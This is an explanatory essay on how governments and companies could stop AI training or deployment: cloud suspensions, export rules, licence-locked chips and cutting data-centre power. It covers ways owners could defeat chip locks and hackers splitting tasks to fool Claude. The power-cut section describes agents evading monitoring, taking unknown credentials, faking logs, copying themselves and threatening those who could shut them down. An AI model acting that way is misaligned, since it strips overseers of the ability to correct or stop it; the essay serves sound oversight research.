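Amazon suspended the account of Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. It told Parler on Saturday 9 January that the suspension would begin just before midnight on Sunday. Amazon said that it had reported to Parler 98 posts that encouraged violence over the previous weeks, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material.

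Parler sued on Monday and asked a federal court in Seattle to order Amazon to restore the service. It argued, among other things, that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January. She pointed out that the contract also let Amazon terminate immediately whenever it had grounds to suspend, and that Parler had not denied breaking the terms. She was ruling on emergency relief, so she decided only that Parler was unlikely to win. Parler dropped the case in March and sued again in state court.

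Parler's chief executive, John Matze, expected the site to be back within about a week. The company had avoided software that works only on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon had promised to preserve its data and help it move. But other suppliers also turned Parler away, and the site was down for five weeks before it returned on 15 February with SkySilk, a small hosting company. A social network can run on ordinary servers, which many companies rent out, but a developer looking for 10,000 AI chips at short notice would have far fewer suppliers to try. It might also have to rewrite its software if it could only get chips of a different make.

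Microsoft moved more slowly against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's cloud on a huge scale. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate, and on 25 September, 50 days after the report, it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. Microsoft said it did so because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued to provide other services to the ministry.

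Microsoft said it had not read the customer's data and had relied on its own business records, including accounts and internal messages. Those records supported parts of the newspaper's story, but Microsoft began this investigation only after the newspaper published the story. An earlier review, which ended in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. A provider can therefore hold the relevant records for a long time without knowing what to look for.

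The unit had reportedly moved its data before Microsoft acted. The Guardian reported that as much as 8,000 terabytes had left Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon. An AI model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only 2 terabytes. Any warning long enough for a developer to defend itself is also long enough to copy the weights elsewhere. To prevent this, a provider would have to suspend access before hearing the developer's defence.

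### When the developer is the supplier

AI developers suspend people too. Most of their customers never rent a chip and instead send requests to a model that the developer runs. A developer can close such an account without touching the hardware or any other customer. It can also see the requests, so it knows much more about what a customer is doing than a cloud provider does. (It can stop its own training as well, as OpenAI did in 2026.)

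In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had detected a group using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It had noticed the activity in mid-September and banned accounts over the next ten days as it identified them. By then the group had aimed at roughly thirty targets and got into a few. The hackers had split the operation into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they worked for a security firm, so disguise can evidently work for a while even when the supplier can read everything.

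A developer can also withdraw access for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to Claude that it sold to Windsurf, a maker of programming software, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive said he had less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The OpenAI deal collapsed, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf's users regained access to Claude.

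### Making identity checks compulsory

Cloud providers decide how closely to examine their customers unless a law sets requirements. The US government has tried several times to impose such requirements.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The rule would also have required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and it would have let the department ban or restrict accounts linked to particular people or countries. It relied on an order President Trump signed in 2021 against foreign hackers who rent American servers, and on President Biden's 2023 AI order. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposed rule would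 not have covered American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommended extending the checks to domestic customers developing the most advanced AI.

Congress has meanwhile turned its attention to Chinese companies that rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Export law covers shipments of goods, software and technology, but a company in China that uses a chip in Malaysia over the internet receives no shipment. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such use. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the department would decide which chips, customers and countries to cover. A 2024 version of the bill stalled in the Senate. The House took up the current version on 12 January 2026, as the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) shows, and passed it, but the Senate had not passed it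 by mid-November.

The department then went ahead without it, through a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip shipments. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or some twenty other countries, or to their subsidiaries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. If our developer with 10,000 chips had a Chinese parent company, it would be using about 13 times the limit.

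The rule also applies to chips delivered long ago. If a data centre starts renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" that needs a licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already served such customers must get a licence within 90 days to continue, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes the rental close to a reversible compute right, because it can continue only with the government's permission.

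The US government regulates foreign data centres largely through their need for more chips, by making customer identity checks a condition of supply. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip exporters to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers' identities and ownership. If the buyer cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that before it ships.

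It is uncertain whether the rule would survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act. A company challenging the rule could also quote the bill's Senate sponsors, who said in December 2025 that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign actors train models on such chips remotely (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025).

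Congress may settle the question soon. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that party leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access, to the annual defence bill. The bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

These measures all concern the customer's identity and nationality. None would require a provider to check whether an American company's training run is dangerous. The Cloud Security Act, a House bill of June 2026, also focuses on foreign adversaries. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

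### Private firms as judges

Many people who welcomed Parler's going offline or Microsoft's decision may still dislike the way it happened. In both cases a company interpreted its own terms, judged the evidence and enforced its decision. In the United States, the constitutional guarantees of free speech and due process bind the government but generally not private companies, so a suspended customer has little to rely on except a contract the provider wrote.

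Some cloud providers also compete with their customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic, but its Gemini models compete with Anthropic's models. If Google suspended an Anthropic training run on safety grounds, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason. The Windsurf episode suggests that suppliers do consider competition when deciding whether to restrict access.

Legal duties can lead companies to refuse too many customers, because serving a prohibited customer risks prosecution while refusing a legitimate one loses only some revenue. Nvidia has already stopped selling to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, and it cited the legal risk from the Remote Access Security Act before the act had become law (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*).

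One remedy is to have a regulator decide instead of the provider. Heim and colleagues keep verification and enforcement separate, so a provider could report what is in its records and a regulator could then rule on the case. The provider would still carry out the suspension, much as a bank freezes an account on a court's instructions. This deals with most of the objection, but it is slower. Amazon took Parler offline little more than a day after its letter, and few regulators could investigate, hear the customer and decide in that time. A workable compromise would let the provider suspend access briefly in an emergency and require an outside decision for anything longer. The provider would then have to judge only whether a case is urgent, but that would still give it a lot of power over a customer whose training run costs millions of dollars a week.

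### Developers that own their data centres

Everything so far depends on the developer and the provider being different companies. That is mostly true for OpenAI and Anthropic. It is not true for Meta at its Prometheus site or for Google, which trains Gemini on its own chips in its own buildings, so no outside firm can suspend their access to that computation.

Heim and colleagues wanted a cloud provider's duties to apply also to companies that develop AI on their own computing, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its computing "internal". This works reasonably well for record-keeping, because an inspector can audit the records later, but badly for enforcement. A company's cloud division would have to report its AI division to the authorities and then cut it off, on the orders of executives who want both divisions to succeed.

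Strict rules for cloud customers would therefore affect developers that rent computing power most, and would give them another reason to build their own data centres. Customers of US providers could also move to providers abroad. A government needs another way to cut off a developer that owns its chips, such as chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed.

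## Chips that stop without a renewed licence

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence, a small file that permits a limited amount of use. Once the chip has used up that amount, it stops until its owner loads another licence. Because the chip itself enforces the limit, the scheme would work on Meta's and Google's own hardware as well as on rented machines.

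Two research groups, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp, proposed the idea for AI chips in 2024, and the engineer James Petrie then worked out two detailed designs. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level code it loads when it starts. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a stronger version that needs new circuits and therefore new chips.

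### Why the licence has to run out

An "off" signal may never reach the chips that regulators worry about most. A smuggled chip may be in an unknown building, with no internet connection, behind shielding that blocks radio. Petrie therefore uses what he calls a deadman's switch, named after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding for the train to move. The body that issues the licences, called the authoriser, stops a chip by not renewing its licence.

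Unplugging the network cable doesn't keep chips with expiring licences running, because they stop when the current licence runs out. It would work if the chips ran until they received a stop signal. The drawback of expiring licences is that a law-abiding owner's chips also stop if the authoriser's servers fail.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip needs no permanent connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that someone could carry the licence to a disconnected chip on a physical drive. This also helps honest developers, many of whom want to keep their most valuable models on machines without internet access.

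### From a random number to a running chip

The scheme depends on digital signatures. The authoriser signs each licence with a private key, which is a secret number. Every chip stores the matching public key and uses it to check the signature. The public key can't be used to sign licences, so an owner who takes the chip apart and reads it still can't forge one.

In the embedded design, the exchange goes as follows:

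1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero, so it cannot do useful work.
2. A circuit on the chip generates a fresh random number, which engineers call a nonce.
3. The owner sends the number to the authoriser, which decides whether to approve further use.
4. If it approves, the authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number and returns it.
5. The circuit checks the signature and the number. If both are right, it adds the licensed amount to the allowance.
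6. Each operation subtracts one from the allowance. At zero, the circuit stops doing a job that the rest of the chip depends on.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a licence. An old licence would work only if the chip happened to generate an old number again. Petrie estimates that if a million chips used 36 trillion licences over five years, with numbers 128 bits long, the chance of a new number matching any earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

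The allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, so a server needs a new licence after every restart. This could be a nuisance in a large training run, where thousands of chips work in step and one missing chip can delay the others.

The licence limits how much a chip computes without revealing what it computes. This protects trade secrets, but the authoriser needs another source of information to decide whether a developer is doing something dangerous. It could ask about the chip's owner, location and purpose before signing the licence, although the owner might lie.

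### One check in firmware or thousands in silicon

Petrie's firmware design uses a simpler licence. It is a file that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100. The chip accepts only a serial number higher than the last one it used, so an old licence won't work again.

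The scheme is attractive because it could be introduced quickly. Petrie estimated in 2024 that developers could build a proof of concept in three months and, in the best case, deploy the system within a year. At startup, Nvidia's H100 chip already checks that Nvidia has signed its firmware, and it can reject older versions. Petrie concluded from Nvidia's documentation that the chip had the most important security features the scheme needs.

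Petrie was less sure that existing chips have enough secure memory. The chip has to record each licence in memory that the owner cannot rewrite, and he guessed that an existing chip might have only tens or hundreds of such bits free. If a chip had 100 free bits and used one for each licence, daily licences would use them up in just over three months. For the bits to last five years, each licence would have to run for about 18 days. The chip could avoid this problem by sending a random number with each request, as in the embedded design, but this makes the system more complicated.

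The firmware design also has a single point of failure. An attacker who gets a chip to start with altered firmware can bypass the licensing system entirely, and Nvidia did not design the H100 to resist an owner with a well-equipped laboratory.

The embedded design puts thousands of copies of the lock on a chip. Each copy, called a "security block", has its own random-number generator, signature checker and counter, and does a small piece of the chip's ordinary work, such as sending data left or right at a junction. Without a licence, the block stops doing that work, and the chip's calculations fail. An attacker would have to get past most or all of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this for every chip.

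Each of these blocks can be built with fewer than 40,000 transistors, including a compact signature checker of about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But every block needs its own licence. For 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to sign a billion licences at each renewal, or about 11,600 a second if it renews them daily. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips among the problems that still need research.

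Thousands of blocks help only if an attacker must defeat them one at a time. A flaw in a design shared by all the blocks would let an attacker defeat them all at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use different signature methods and some that compare stored secrets instead of using cryptography. Ansari points out that the blocks are also vulnerable because they lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them.

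### How long a licence should last

Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the developer gets 40% of that in practice. In one day, the chips do

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Suppose the authoriser renews every licence one morning and learns an hour later that the developer is training something dangerous. If the licences last one day, the developer can do at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ more operations before the chips stop, roughly a third of the 10²⁵ at which the September House bill would generally count a system as advanced. If the licences last 30 days, the developer can do about 10²⁶, enough to start and finish a new run ten times the size of the bill's threshold.

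The true limit is looser than this for two reasons. First, a licence that counts clock cycles limits running time rather than work done, so a developer could do more by using its chips more efficiently, up to a theoretical maximum of about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. Second, owners may hold several licences at once. For the firmware design, Petrie recommends storing spare licences so that a late renewal doesn't interrupt legitimate work, but an owner with 30 unused daily licences effectively has a 30-day licence. To prevent stockpiling, the authoriser could issue more licences only after each chip sends a signed report that it has used its earlier ones.

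If licences are very short, even a brief fault in the licensing system could stop the chips. Petrie suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps days, for people to restore a broken connection or deliver licences another way. If the system failed for longer than that, the 100,000 chips would lose 2.4 million chip-hours a day, worth $4.8 million at the $2 price assumed earlier. An authoriser might issue longer licences in quiet times and shorter ones when it was worried. But it cannot shorten a licence that it has already issued, so it would have to switch to shorter ones well before an emergency.

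Ansari describes a design from RAND, a US research organisation, that slows a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, instead of stopping it completely. At that speed, the 100,000 chips would need 289 days to do 10²⁵ operations. The owner could probably still test the machines and retrieve files, but a large training run would be impractical.

Designers can also choose which kind of use counts against the licence. O'Gara and colleagues list energy, arithmetic operations, memory traffic and traffic between chips among the possibilities. A limit on traffic between chips would mainly affect work that needs many chips at once, including frontier training, while small jobs on single chips could continue.

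### Attacks on the chip and on the keys

Ordinary chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but a chip that stops without a renewed licence may have to resist attacks by its owner, who has physical access to it and no time limit.

The easiest attacks would target the licence itself. An owner might try to use it twice, copy it to another chip, or forge one. If engineers implement the safeguards properly, the random number or serial number prevents reuse, the chip's unique identity prevents copying, and the signature prevents forgery. An owner might also interfere with the meter that counts usage, or look for a way to run jobs on parts of the chip that no security block controls. Designers can compare readings from several meters and check the chip's layout for unguarded paths.

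Physical attacks are harder to rule out. An attacker can try to disturb a chip electrically while it performs a check, or alter its circuits with laboratory equipment. Defences include sensors that detect the disturbance, checks at unpredictable times, and important circuits placed so close together that cutting one damages another. Someone inside the design firm or the factory might plant a weakness, so Petrie wants auditors to take apart and photograph a sample of finished chips.

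The scheme can tolerate some successful attacks. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, mainly by a secret private project with about $1 billion to spend. If unlocking each chip cost $100,000, unlocking 10,000 would take the whole budget. Unlocking them all by copying a file would cost almost nothing, so designers worry far more about shared software flaws than about attacks that require delicate work on each chip.

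The security requirements also depend on whether the owner minds getting caught. A US company that wants to stay in business can't openly disable the locks on its chips, so seals that reveal tampering might be enough. A government that has seized the chips, or has decided to break an agreement, may not care who finds out. Ansari thinks existing technology is still a long way from being able to resist a state with physical access to the hardware.

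Even a perfect lock depends on the authoriser's private key. A thief with the key could issue unlimited licences. If somebody destroyed every copy of the key, no chip could ever get another licence, and a temporary stop would become permanent. Keeping more backup copies reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft.

Petrie recommends encrypted backups in different places and hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that sign files without releasing the key. He also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. If any three of five parties could approve one, the system would survive the loss of two keys or the theft of two. (The parties could be governments, which would then share control of the chips.)

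If someone stole the authoriser's private key, the manufacturer could replace the matching public key in the firmware design with an update, at least on chips whose owners install it. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit. This prevents tampering, but it also means the manufacturer can't change the key after a theft, so the affected chips would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chips worked. The firmware design also requires the manufacturer to protect its own key for signing firmware, because anybody who stole that key could produce official-looking firmware with no licence check.

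### Rules that can change after the sale

A simple licence lets a chip run or stops it, whatever the job. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are meant to be more selective. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which a sealed enclosure holds the AI chip and a small second processor. All data and instructions pass through the second processor, which can check them against a set of rules and block any violations. One possible rule would require a licence only for computations above a certain size. A developer could then lose permission for a large training run and still serve its existing customers.

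A chip's rules could change after it is sold. An agreed number of parties would sign each update, and a chip that went without one for, say, three months would stop. Owners might fear that each update would be stricter than the last and that they could not refuse it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

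If somebody broke the seal, the enclosure would erase its secrets and permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This makes tampering expensive, but it is the least reversible action in any of these designs. If the sensors gave one false alarm a year for every thousand chips, an owner of 100,000 chips who did nothing wrong would lose about 100 a year.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) sets a target of roughly 1% to 2% added cost in typical use, or 5% if regulations require the system. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic went through a second processor. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were confident some version was technically feasible, but not that it could be secure enough without making the chips much worse value.

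### Commercial licences and a failed limit

Companies have sold chips with licensed features for ordinary commercial reasons. Intel On Demand let owners of Xeon server processors buy licences to activate extra circuits already on the chip, for example to speed up data analysis. Intel has since dropped the programme. TechSpot reports that the company archived its public code for it on 10 November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the programme gradually vanished from Intel's public plans. Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can license features on an advanced chip, but it is poor evidence that customers like the arrangement. It also controlled optional extras, so a customer without a licence still had a working processor.

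Nvidia's virtual GPU software is closer to a licence that expires. It lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, and each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server for a limited time. A virtual machine without a licence runs normally for a short period, then the software reduces its performance in stages. Nvidia's customers accept this on business machines. But the software enforces the limit, and the physical GPU works without that software, so this example doesn't show that a lock would withstand an owner determined to break it.

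Nvidia also tried to stop its customers from using gaming cards for Ethereum mining, a way to earn cryptocurrency by computation, because it wanted the cards to go to gamers. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit in many set-ups. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards.

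Offline licensing avoids one difficulty of the mining limiter, because the chip does not need to recognise what kind of job it is running. But human error remains a risk. Petrie warns that if a manufacturer signs and releases one faulty version of the firmware, owners who keep that version could exploit the fault indefinitely. The manufacturer can block old versions only on chips that receive a newer one. Nvidia made a similar mistake with the 2021 driver, and the miners who used it had far less at stake than a government or an AI company would.

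### What engineers have built

Commercial chips already check firmware signatures, block older firmware, prove their identity with built-in keys and count their own operations. But nobody appears to have combined these functions into a working licence system for AI chips that can resist a hostile owner. In April 2026, two years after Petrie suggested that a firmware version might take 12 months, Ansari still rated hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototype.

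This delay doesn't prove that Petrie was wrong about the engineering, because his estimate assumed that a chip maker would do the work, and no chip maker is known to have tried. Only the manufacturer can sign the firmware, so outside researchers can't install the system on an H100.

Petrie calculated the size of the embedded design from published circuits, but no factory has made a chip with thousands of these blocks, so nobody has been able to attack one. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) verified a related, signal-triggered switch in the design code for two GPUs but did not manufacture a chip.

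FlexHEGs are at an early demonstration stage. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported work on a prototype made from ordinary components for under $5,000 a unit, with the AI processor making up most of the cost. It was not meant to meet all their security requirements. The prototype can show that the parts work together, but it is still unknown how well a finished system would resist attack.

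### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia became the centre of the argument over kill switches in the summer of 2025. A bipartisan group in Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in May. The bill would have required manufacturers to include technology for detecting smuggled chips and allowed for later measures, possibly including remote kill switches, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

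China then asked whether such switches already existed. The United States had just allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. PC Gamer reports that at the end of July, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor (a hidden means of access). Nvidia denied that it did.

A few days later, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argued that a built-in switch gives hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack, and that customers would stop trusting US technology. Medical scanners and air-traffic radar use Nvidia's GPUs, as do AI data centres, so a successful attack might do serious damage. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

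Reber also cited the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. It encrypted communications but gave the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it, and the project failed.

Some of these objections don't fit offline licensing very well. Reber was writing mainly about secret backdoors and about switches that disable chips without the user's knowledge. A licence requirement can be public, outsiders can be allowed to inspect its design, and the chip need not accept remote commands. The authoriser's key also can't be used to read the owner's data, whereas the government's keys to the Clipper chip existed for that purpose. Medical scanners could be exempt if the requirement applied only to the most powerful data-centre chips, which made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

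The objection about a single point of failure is much stronger. Whoever controls the signing system could stop every chip that depends on it by refusing to renew licences. A hacker could also stop them by shutting the system down for long enough. Splitting the signing key reduces the danger of one thief or one corrupt official, but it gives each renewal more ways to fail. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that users of the Clipper chip could keep its encryption while defeating the government's access to it. Clipper could therefore have added risk for honest users while failing to control the people it was meant for, and a badly designed licensing scheme could do the same.

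Customers' trust is also a commercial problem. Petrie suggested that chip makers might welcome licensing if it let them sell to countries that export controls would otherwise bar them from. But a foreign buyer would then depend on the US government, or whoever held the keys, to keep its data centres running, and the key holder might use that dependence for political pressure. China objected to the mere possibility of such control. Other countries might accept it if they had no good alternative, but it would also give them a reason to buy from Huawei or develop their own chips.

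Congress has so far moved towards tracking chips rather than switching them off. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. That version required location checks on chips, made manufacturers report suspected smuggling, and told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. By early November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

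On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee approved the Act's inclusion in the final version. This was the last such approval it needed, but it was still not law. Eastland reports that the Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Neither measure requires a chip to stop working. A location check could later become a condition for renewing a licence, but that would need the licensing system as well.

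Nvidia has changed its position on chip tracking. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called it untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). The software, Fleet Intelligence, can show where processors are so that the US government can audit them. Nvidia has not made a similar concession on kill switches, but its change on tracking is a reason for some caution about industry claims that a control is technically impossible.

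### Chips already sold

New hardware requirements don't cover the chips that owners already have. The cheapest remedy is a firmware update, if the chips have the necessary security features. The manufacturer would have to write and sign it, and the owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel them where the law allows. Otherwise, BIS, the US export regulator, could require the update from owners who want to keep their "presumption of approval" for future chip purchases, or manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Each updated chip could send a signed report to prove that it no longer accepts the old firmware.

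These incentives work best on large, visible companies that want to keep buying chips. A smuggler has no warranty to lose and would never install the update. Firmware licensing might help a government suspend a known American developer but do little about chips the government can no longer locate. A developer that bought its chips without a licensing condition might also claim compensation if one were imposed later.

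Engineers could instead add hardware to existing machines. Petrie and Aarne consider swapping the network card, which connects a chip to other machines, for one that checks whether the rules are being followed. They also consider adding a monitoring device in a spare slot and enclosing the equipment in a protective case. The manufacturer would not have to redesign its chip, but technicians would have to visit the data centres, and an attacker might find it easier to separate the new part from the old one.

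The slowest option is to wait for licensed chips to replace the others. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034. AI may advance faster than the chips are replaced, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers keep adding to the stock of chips without any such mechanism.

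Even then, the older chips would still work. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days, however fast the newest chips had become. A government that wanted to stop them would need to control the account, the building or the electricity supply.

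## Cutting electricity to data centres

Every AI chip needs electricity, whoever owns it and whatever firmware it has, so cutting the power should work even if every other method fails. *Un-unpluggability*, an essay on systems that are hard to shut down, describes a visit to the UK's foreign ministry, where officials asked whether they could just unplug AI if it got too dangerous. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks unplugging a single building or data centre "could be trivially easy", according to the Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*.

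A month after Vermeer's remark, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) published *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab. It finds that under current law, neither federal nor state authorities in the US could quickly stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. This is compatible with Vermeer's view that cutting the power is easy, which applies to someone who controls the building and wants to switch it off. Colgan and colleagues consider cases where the people in control won't or can't do so.

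### A ladder with the grid at the top

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control system in six steps. Cutting the data centre off from the grid is the last because it is the least precise and most expensive.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
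| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
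| 5 | Force others to disconnect the site from the internet | Internet carriers, exchanges and the building's operator | Many private companies must act, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electricity grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

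There are already signs of problems with the first two steps. Colgan and colleagues report that AI agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials their operators didn't know about.

Officials would need the sixth step only if the others had failed. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or might have lost the ability to act. The system might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. The people in charge might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable hostile system would try to cause all of these failures, for example by deceiving or threatening the people who could order a shutdown. The failures are therefore not independent, and their combined probability can't be estimated by multiplying four small probabilities together.

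Steps 4 and 6 both cut off electricity, but at different points. At step 4, the operator can open the switches between the computers and every source of power, including on-site generators. At step 6, the utility can cut only the incoming line. The ability to cut all power to the computers therefore lies mostly with the operator, a private company.

### Why a utility can't simply flip the switch

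The main obstacle is legal, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains. Grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer that endangers people thousands of miles away.

Utilities generally have a duty to serve their customers. State rules typically let them disconnect a customer for nonpayment after a warning, or immediately if the customer's electrical equipment is hazardous. A data centre running a dangerous AI agent might meet neither condition. A utility manager who cut off its power because an official telephoned would take a large legal risk, since the customer could sue for the losses. A court order would remove that legal risk, but Heatmap News notes that it could arrive after the agent had copied itself elsewhere.

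Colgan and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies rent space. The licence gives the model's developer no control over the agent or its hardware. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

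The electricity supplier could stop this agent only by cutting off every other tenant in the building as well. Suppose the model takes up 2 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy would fit on four servers with eight chips each, which together draw about 40 kilowatts. If the whole building draws 50 megawatts, the agent uses less than a thousandth of the power, and the supplier could not pick it out from the electricity meter.

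The case also depends on the agent being capable enough to break into hundreds of organisations but not having found anywhere else to run. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and order a shutdown. The case is more believable if the model is large, because the hospitals and utilities it breaks into probably won't have dozens of spare AI chips.

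### Batteries and diesel generators

The white paper identifies five failure modes that could undermine a shutdown order, including the difficulty of locating the agent, legal and institutional uncertainty, and backup power. Backup power is the easiest of these to check against real events.

When the grid supply fails, batteries in a typical data centre take over at once and run for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Many sites also disconnect from the grid when the supply is unstable. NS Energy describes a common scheme that counts voltage disturbances and switches the site to backup after three within a minute. The site then stays on backup until somebody reconnects it by hand.

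In July 2024, six faults struck the grid in Northern Virginia in quick succession. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power. The American Public Power Association, summarising an investigation by the grid reliability body NERC, reports that the data centres' own controls disconnected them, not utility equipment. In February 2025, data centres drawing 1,800 megawatts disconnected in the same way, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*.

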